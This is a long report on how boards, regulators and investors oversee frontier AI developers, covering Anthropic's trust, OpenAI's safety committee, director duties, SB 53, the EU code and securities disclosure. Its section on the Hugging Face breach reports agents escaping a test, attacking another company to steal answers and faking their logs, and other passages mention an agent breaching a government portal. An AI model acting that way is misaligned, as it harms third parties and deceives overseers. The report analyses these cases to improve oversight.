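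The trust has gained some power to correct this. On April 29, 2026, Anthropic authorised it to request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The Next Web and thezvi both pointed out that the trust had not requested a review by the time Anthropic published its August report. That report raised two risk ratings and disclosed the missing filters on the contractor platforms, which were strong reasons to request one. METR reviewed two of the report's sections in the autumn, but a review requested by the trust could also have covered the section on weapons.

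The trust may soon have a second route. It is one of four parties that can judge a report to be "significantly redacted". Once Anthropic's models have passed the threshold for automating AI research, that judgment makes an outside review compulsory. The company's November statement to investors suggests that its models have already passed this threshold.

The trust's power to choose directors underlies these procedures. The trustees hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke joined them, so they lose no money if a release is delayed. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. But in early October one of those four seats was vacant, according to loops, so the trust did not have a majority in practice. The trust had chosen three of the remaining directors and stockholders the other three, with the chief executive breaking ties. Mowshowitz also concluded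 from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on release decisions. Directors can still overrule or dismiss a chief executive, as at any company, but they have to learn of a decision in time to overrule it.

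### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee was weak at first. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Altman had left the committee by September. Peters reported that OpenAI then said company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases and that the committee could delay a release.

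The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI's business. It got its strongest power in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for the company's restructuring. According to Delaware News (2025), it can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so management can't end the discussion by showing that a model is below a threshold. When the directors of the business decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained.

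The committee's powers are clearer than the information it receives. Computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which had four members in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). SecurityWeek reported that he does not sit on the business's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information it receives on AI safety decisions. This access helps if the board withholds information from the committee, but not if management withholds it from both. OpenAI's framework also lets the committee demand reports from management, which is useful once its members know what to ask for.

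In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. He is a longtime AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government, and he observes the business's board without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still makes the initial decision on most releases, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the committee steps in only if it chooses to. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many foundation directors also sit on the business's board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

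Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under its 2025 framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan and take it to the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or a compliance council at Google. Since September 2025 the company has also promised to review a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal deployments. Senior executives lead the councils, including co-founder Shane Legg, who led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. These executives probably understand the evidence better than most outside directors would, but they are judging their colleagues' work, and Google publishes little about what they see or how often they refuse approval.

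### What OpenAI's board heard before November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. He returned within days, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had voted against him left.

Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, in her view, the board could not tell how well those processes worked or what to change about them.

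In 2025, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported more specific incidents. She wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had approved one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India before release without the panel's approval. By Hagey's account, nobody mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director heard about it from an employee in the corridor while leaving.

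Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified about the dismissal in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He acknowledged that much of the material came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the other people involved. The directors who doubted Altman's account were therefore relying heavily on Murati's.

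Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Altman's dismissal, answered her criticism by citing an outside law firm's review. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

Taylor's reply concerns why the board dismissed Altman. It doesn't address Toner's complaint, which was about whether the board had accurate information about safety. Inaccurate information could itself have helped to destroy trust between the board and Altman. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't settle the question. But if Hagey's account is right, Toner's request for the approval documents was more useful than discussing Altman's candour, because a director can check in an hour whether the panel gave its approval.

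### What Delaware law expects of directors

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware law lets stockholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to monitor it. Under a test dating from the 1996 Caremark case, directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports.

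*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people in 2015. The directors argued that the company followed food safety regulations and that managers regularly reported to them on operations, but the Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. According to the complaint, no board committee dealt with food safety, no procedure required managers to report on it, and the minutes showed no regular discussion of it. Managers had received a series of alarming test results, while the board had heard favourable news. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and said that directors had to try to set up their own way of hearing about it.

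In 2021 the state's Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing's board, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that managers raised the subject when they saw fit. After the first crash, the chief executive assured the directors that the aircraft was safe, and they treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let both kinds of claim proceed, that the board had no proper reporting system for safety and that it had ignored the warning of the first crash. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

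Managers had chosen when to report and what to include, so reassuring reports did not protect either board at this stage. A director can't learn much from favourable reports when managers send only the ones they choose to send.

In both rulings, the courts assumed that the stockholders' allegations were true to decide whether the cases could continue, and neither court found a director liable. Stockholders have to show bad faith, and most such suits fail. Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk, and in 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims of this kind over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages. An AI developer's directors could argue that releasing a lawful model was a business decision. That argument would be harder to make at Anthropic, whose certificate of incorporation names the responsible development of AI as the company's purpose.

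Anthropic's regular risk reports and quarterly updates on breaches would help its directors with the first part of the duty. The second part depends on how they respond to bad news. After the August disclosure about the weapons filters, for example, a careful board would have asked who was now looking for similar gaps, set a deadline for the answer, and recorded both the question and the deadline.

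### Testing whether a decision-maker understands

Minutes can show that directors asked about a safety case, but not that they understood it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a method for testing that understanding. They worry that developers now write safety cases in a hurry and with AI tools, which can produce a coherent document that no human fully grasps. A good safety case may therefore no longer be evidence that somebody understood the system.

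In their method, the decision-maker writes a personal understanding statement based on the analysis supplied. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D." The statement has to support that claim for four things: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and the reasons for facing this decision instead of another. The last is easy to neglect. A director might understand everything about releasing the agent to all customers but not notice that the company could release it to 100 of them first.

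For each of the four, the decision-maker has to demonstrate five capabilities. The tests below are adapted to the record-keeping agent:

| Capability | What the director has to do | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the conclusion follows from the evidence | With the paper closed, explain why 3,000 clean runs support a bound of 1 in 500 and not 1 in 1,000 |
| Explain | Put the argument in their own words | Describe the grading problem to an office manager, who must then be able to repeat it |
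| Predict | Work out what would follow if a fact changed | Say which of the five claims would be in trouble if the graders missed every blanked record |
| Challenge | Find weaknesses | Find an error that the staff have planted in the paper |
| Revise | Say how the argument or the decision would have to change | Propose a release that would still be defensible if the one-hour limit on sessions failed |

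Directors can rely on someone else's understanding of a part of the argument, provided that they know what the part does and can say why they trust that person. The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand, recording how well they grasp each item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. A director of the agent's developer could admit to not knowing how a language model chooses its next word and still decide, because the argument rests on counts of deletions. But the decision would depend on understanding why graders who catch half of the planted failures might catch a smaller share of the real ones. A director who didn't understand this would have to learn it, find someone they had good reason to trust on the point, or decline to decide.

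The register can also include unease. One member of the research team wrote that an argument with five controls, each closing a different gap, seemed so complete that it made them wary. Under this method, such a feeling is a reason to look for something the writers left out.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method over 12 weeks on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. Four people played the experts and the decision-maker. They began with DeepMind's case that the model could not scheme, but it fit badly. It covered use inside Google, and its threshold for severe harm, which they took to be $1 billion, was 100 times the loss the robotics company would accept. They eventually replaced the decision about whether to deploy with a smaller one about whether to keep investing in safeguards. Writing the statements also led team members to admit gaps in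 their understanding of an argument they had helped build.

However, the team designed the tests but did not take them, and nobody has tried them on real decision-makers. It is unknown whether busy directors would agree to take them, or whether those who passed would make better decisions. The researchers also leave open how a chief executive can justify relying on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who in turn relies on the safety engineers.

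In the trial design, experts on the safety case would mark many of the tests. In a company, those experts may have written the case and want it approved, so a board should use an examiner with no stake in the release. A director can also fully understand an argument that is wrong. Someone who had passed all five tests on Anthropic's February risk report would still not have known about the contractor platforms it left out.

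Even so, a board could adopt the prediction test immediately. The staff ask what would happen to their conclusion if one fact changed, and each director writes down an answer before the staff give theirs. This takes ten minutes, and a director who answers wrong learns what to ask about next.

### A statement for the board

The staff could put the following half-page to the directors, with the full assessment attached:

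> We ask the board to approve the release of the record-keeping agent to English-speaking customers, in sessions of up to an hour, once we have finished a two-day check of our graders. We expect no more than 25,000 wrongful deletions in the first year, a limit that the product team set and the board has not reviewed. Our graders flagged no wrongful deletions in 3,000 test runs, but they caught only 50 of the 100 that we planted. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, the results are consistent with up to 20,000 wrongful deletions in the 10 million uses that the sales team forecasts, a figure nobody has checked. The grading is our weakest point, because three of our five claims depend on the graders and they may miss records that the agent blanks out. We will plant 100 blanked records and withdraw this request if the graders catch fewer than 40. Customers can restore a deleted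 record for 30 days. Our three experts put the chance that a customer permanently loses 10,000 or more records in the first year at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. We recommend paying $100,000 for three months of longer storage while we survey 50 customers. One of our six reviewers opposes release before the survey, and her reasons are attached. We have not tested the agent against people trying to trick it. In two of 20 eight-hour sessions, it prepared a deletion without asking and then cancelled it. If a customer reports a blanked record, or use passes one million in a month, we will tell the board within a day and stop adding customers until the board has met. We will not retrain the agent without new approval.

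The statement begins with the request, so directors know what they are reading for. It names a result that would make the staff withdraw, and they committed to it before running the check. It also reports the dissent, which a summary by the majority would probably drop. But it is still the work of people who want to release the agent, and a director should press them on it:

| Question | Why it matters here |
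|---|---|
| "Had the product team seen the test results when it chose 25,000?" | A limit chosen to fit the results can't tell the board whether they are acceptable. |
| "How sure are you that the graders catch half?" | Catching 50 of 100 is compatible with a true share of 40%. The tests would then allow 25,000 deletions, which uses up the whole margin. |
| "What kinds of use did the tests leave out?" | If 5% of uses were of an untested kind, they could add 10,000 deletions. With up to 19,000 from the rest, the total could pass the limit. |
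| "Can we hear from the reviewer who objected, without her manager in the room?" | The directors have only the majority's word for how serious her objection is. |
| "What did you cut from the earlier drafts?" | The staff may have dropped a caveat for length that a director would have acted on. |
| "How would anyone notice a blanked record?" | The promise to stop depends on a customer reporting one, and customers can take weeks to notice even missing records. |
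| "What would we lose by waiting three weeks for the survey?" | If the answer is "very little", the board has a better option than the one in the request. |

The staff could answer the second question by planting another 300 deletions for the graders to find. If the graders again caught half, the true share they catch would probably be at least 45%. The test results would then be consistent with as many as about 22,000 wrongful deletions, and the board would have some margin again.

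## Reporting to regulators and investors

If the directors approve the record-keeping agent, no AI safety law will require the company to report 20,000 wrongful deletions to officials. California's law focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the EU's strictest rules cover only the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of those models must report to officials, and any company that sells shares to the public must report to investors. How much a developer must disclose about its own doubts depends on which of the two it is reporting to.

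### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the risks from its own internal use of models. It chooses the thresholds itself. Breaking its own framework is a violation, so a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" carries less legal risk than a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific threshold. The developer can also change a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

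With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must include "summaries" of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. None of the required items covers assumptions, ranges or disagreements among staff.

Developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law doesn't specify how thorough an assessment has to be, so the content of a summary depends on how much the developer has assessed.

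Suppose a developer's staff estimate a 0.2% chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe in its first year. Their experts' estimates range from 0.01% to 3%, and their main test missed half of the failures they planted. The developer could write, "We assessed catastrophic risk under our framework and found it to be low. One outside evaluator took part." That would probably satisfy the list, but it would omit the 3% estimate and the missed failures.

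The ban on false statements might apply to such a summary. Developers of frontier models may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Leaving out the missed failures could arguably make "low" misleading, much as the driverless-car company Cruise misled its regulators about a 2023 crash by leaving out the worst part.

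The ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. Anthropic's February risk report would be a hard case. The company assessed its weapons risk without considering the contractor platforms where its filters were off. There is no sign of bad faith, so the argument would be over whether the omission was material and whether a reasonable developer would have checked those platforms.

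Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while revising the bill. The penalty clause names only large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller ones too. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

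### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms specific to such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

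A signatory must give the AI Office a model report before releasing a model. The report must contain a "detailed justification" for accepting the remaining risk, including the safety margin. The margin must allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The code's examples include tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is in effect how well calibrated the developer has been.

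Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards once it completes 60% of a weapons test. If the developer's earlier models gained up to 15 points after release as users built better tools around them, it should leave a 15-point margin and act at 45%. A report that gave only the score and the 60% limit would make a model at 50% look safe.

The developer must also list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would "no longer hold". For an overseer, this is the most useful sentence in the code, because it commits the developer in advance. If one of the conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. Anthropic could have used such a condition in August, when it published its misalignment argument before reviewing the transcripts of the UK institute's hacking test.

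The report also describes the limitations of each safeguard and uncertainties about how customers will use the model, and it includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. Officials can check the samples for grading errors themselves, although five would rarely reveal an uncommon error.

The code is weaker on the risk estimate itself, which can be purely qualitative. Its examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely." The developer with estimates from 0.01% to 3% could therefore write "unlikely" and still follow the code, though it would have to explain its margin and assumptions.

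The public sees much less than the AI Office does. According to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's safety text, the AI Office gets the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Developers publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can be "high-level". A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must already contain the justification and the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

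The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that some of the act's definitions closely follow California's law, but that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. That office might be the easiest place in the United States to require developers to state their uncertainty, because doing so may not take a new statute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty in the final version as $1 million per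 violation, while the law firm's summary of the earlier version gave it as $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further on checking with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). An auditor may well ask how sure the developer was, but the audit can also confirm that staff followed a procedure without testing whether their conclusion was right.

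The table compares the main documents, including the registration statement that a company files before selling shares in the United States:

| Document | Must the developer state its uncertainty? | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| California transparency report | No, unless leaving it out would be misleading | The public |
| California summary of internal-use risk | No, with the same exception | A few state officials |
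| EU model report | Yes, about margins, assumptions and safeguards, but the estimate can be a single word | The AI Office |
| EU public summary | No | The public |
| US registration statement | Only where leaving it out would mislead investors | Investors and the securities regulator |

Only the EU model report requires developers to explain their doubts routinely, and the report isn't public.

### Who heard about the Hugging Face breach

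During an internal hacking test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents found a software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. OpenAI also notified the EU AI Office.

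California's officials took no report under SB 53. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers only four kinds of event:

| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
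| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind does not require injury. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". On a plain reading, that exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. The state could still say that the episode did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is a matter of judgement.

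The account of the faked logs comes from an investigation that METR and Redwood Research published on August 26, sixteen days after the hearing. If officials relied on what OpenAI had disclosed by the hearing, they may not have known about evidence relevant to the fourth category. Under the statute, the developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, so a company that reads the definition narrowly can prevent officials from considering a broader reading.

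OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, but the investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. State officials therefore had no independent account of what the company knew in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked.

The emergency office told Mission Local that it does not expect AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents under SB 53. That is a fair limit, since trivial reports could easily overwhelm officials. But a swarm of agents that escapes, deceives its developer and attacks another company is close to the kind of incident the law's authors wanted to be warned about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation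 into the breach. OpenAI itself has since asked for a stronger law.

The new state laws would not obviously have changed the outcome. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, which no breakout so far has clearly met.

OpenAI did report the breach in Europe, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. The code asks signatories to report a serious cyberattack within five days of learning that their model was involved. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that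 this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The uncertainty over the definition has already affected reporting. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

In October the AI Office judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January,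 but on December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Both companies may argue that the Act exempts research, since the incidents happened during tests.

An incomplete report can still be useful if the developer marks what it doesn't know. Under the code, a signatory must record any required information it lacks in its first report, then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. By contrast, after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

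### Complaints about misleading safety statements

In an early test of SB 53, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misalignment, Fortune reported. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber capability, and the group read the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

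Whichever side was right, the ambiguity helped OpenAI. A clearer framework would have shown whether the company had complied. Regulators who want to enforce frameworks should therefore check them for loose wording when developers publish them, because once a dispute begins, the developer can choose the reading that suits it.

No single federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour. The Federal Trade Commission can, however, act against deceptive practices, which could include hiding known weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). The commission has long held that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that writes "tests show" must have tests that support the claim. Unlike SB 53, the law on deceptive practices has no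 exception for good faith, because a claim can deceive customers regardless of intent.

In mid-October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the commission was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

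The commission can subpoena internal documents that readers of a system card never see, though a subpoena does not mean it has found that anyone lied. If staff wrote "our graders catch half of all failures" in March and the company advertised "rigorously tested" in April, investigators could compare the two statements. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks it, so the documents may matter more than the penalty.

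### What Anthropic told investors

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended the registration statement for its share sale and disclosed that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up.

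The statement is better than a bare announcement because it shows what kind of evidence is behind the conclusion, so an investor can tell that Anthropic is making a forecast. Acting on a forecast is also sensible, since safeguards may arrive too late if a company starts building them only after a speed-up.

But the basis can also reassure readers, many of whom will infer that current models have not yet reached the threshold. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. A company that was 95% sure of a dramatic speed-up by January could also write the same sentence as one that saw a 55% chance of it by 2028. Overseers should therefore ask for the date, size and probability of the expected speed-up.

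The audience makes the sentence harder to interpret. Investors may see faster research as a reason to buy the shares, while a safety regulator would see it as a reason for more scrutiny. Anthropic had an incentive to describe the speed-up as small in August and may have had one to describe it as large in November. The two statements are compatible, but an overseer who read only one would have a poor idea of what the company believed.

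Securities law gives companies a stronger reason to be careful than SB 53 does. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement can sue the company over a materially false statement, or over an omission that makes a statement misleading, without proving intent to deceive. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court applied this to opinions. A sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

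That principle applies to residual uncertainty more directly than anything in SB 53. If a developer told investors "we believe the risk from our models is low", and the belief rested on a survey whose lowest answer was "<50%", a court might well find that investors needed to know about the survey. But the principle protects only investors, and only when the information would matter to their decisions about shares. A serious danger to the public might have little effect on the share price until it caused harm.

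A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had discovered a privacy flaw in its Google+ network, but then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. An AI developer that warns that its agents "could" access systems without permission has the same problem if the agents have already done so. Overseers should check each "could" and "may" in a filing against the company's incident reports.

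Publicly traded companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If a company's AI agent broke into another business's systems, the incident might not qualify, even if it revealed a serious failure of control.

### Whether liability makes developers more candid

The case for liability is that a developer gains from sounding safe and, without a penalty, risks only its reputation if it exaggerates. The threat of a lawsuit gives its lawyers a reason to ask the safety team for the evidence behind each sentence, and gives the safety team an argument for keeping caveats that the marketing department wants to drop. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, which makes a false statement less likely to stay hidden.

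One objection to SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements is that developers will write less, or will write in words that nobody can prove false. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, argued that the ban gives AI companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another thought that silence was probably safest. The law requires reports, so developers can't be completely silent, but they can stop at the required minimum, which is a summary. Anthropic's risk reports contain far more than SB 53 requires, and a prosecutor could call any of the additional claims misleading.

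Vague statements are hard to prove false, so liability falls mostly on specific ones. Lawyers who want to reduce a company's legal risk will prefer "our grading is robust" to "our graders catch at least 90% of failures".

Research on company earnings suggests that legal liability speeds up the reporting of bad news that will come out anyway, but discourages estimates that may turn out wrong. Skinner (1994) found that companies were more likely to announce earnings early when the news was bad, which he attributed to the fear of lawsuits. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress made it harder in 1995 to sue over them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them. Earnings are much easier to check than catastrophic risk, so liability could discourage safety claims more than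 it discourages earnings forecasts.

A legislature could treat known facts and forecasts differently. Developers should face penalties for hiding incidents, failed tests and known gaps in their safeguards. For forecasts and probabilities, the law should require developers to give an estimate and its basis, and protect them if the estimate was honest and they disclosed its weaknesses. SB 53's good-faith exception already provides this protection, but the law doesn't require the estimate or its basis. The EU code comes closer to requiring them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, 2026) proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early, candid incident reports. A company should lose such protection if it withholds something it knew, because otherwise the law would reward selective candour.

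### Proposals for independent verification

Even with perfect rules about wording, officials would still depend on the developer's evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice, describes the state's approach: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

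So far the state relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power of its own to test a model or to demand the evidence behind a summary. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step. The report discloses that some of the people who worked on it have since moved to the emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI. They know the practical difficulties well, but the state should also seek advice from people who have no stake in how it applies the law.

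An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believed the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He may be right that it would have required the breach to be reported. It is less clear that an annual audit would have prevented the breach, because an auditor who visited in January could easily have missed a flaw in a test that OpenAI ran in June.

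GovAI also recommends that developers report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones. It would specify which data developers must preserve. These rules would address the main weakness of the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI agreed the scope with the people investigating it, and a statutory investigator could have started in May.

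The EU already requires some outside checking. Signatories of the code must generally involve independent evaluators or justify their absence, and must let those evaluators control the publication of their findings. The code limits most publication delays to 30 business days for researchers who test a model after its release. But there are few officials to read the results. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in 2025 that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 staff. Without enough specialists, the office could receive a careful account of a developer's uncertainty and have nobody free to question it.

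California could start without an inspectorate. SB 53 already requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published safety documents, so the legislature could give the Office of Emergency Services the right to read that material.

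## Cases where reliability was overstated to overseers

Nuclear and aviation regulators have inspectors, legal powers and access to records that California's emergency office lacks, yet they and other overseers have accepted assurances that the evidence did not support. In the six cases below, inquiries, official reviews or prosecutors later compared what the overseers were told with what was known at the time.

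Overstatements of reliability can come from deceit, honest overconfidence or poor presentation. In deceit, someone knows an overseer will form a false belief and intends it or lets it happen. People who are honestly overconfident believe the unsupported claim themselves. In poor presentation, the document includes the warning, but a busy reader will probably miss it. Overseers need to tell these causes apart because a penalty for lying won't fix a slide that its author thought was clear.

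### The Reactor Safety Study, 1975

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, an attempt to calculate the risk from the country's nuclear plants. The commission's predecessor had begun the work in 1972 to support recommendations to Congress on the law governing compensation for nuclear accidents. According to the press release, nuclear plants were "about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents" than other human activities, and a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. The commission's chairman called the study "a soundly based and impressive work".

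Nobody could have observed a rate of one in five billion, so the study team traced the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimated the probability of each. Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, wrote to the commission about his misgivings, particularly over the Executive Summary. In 1977 the commission appointed the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review of the study with six other specialists.

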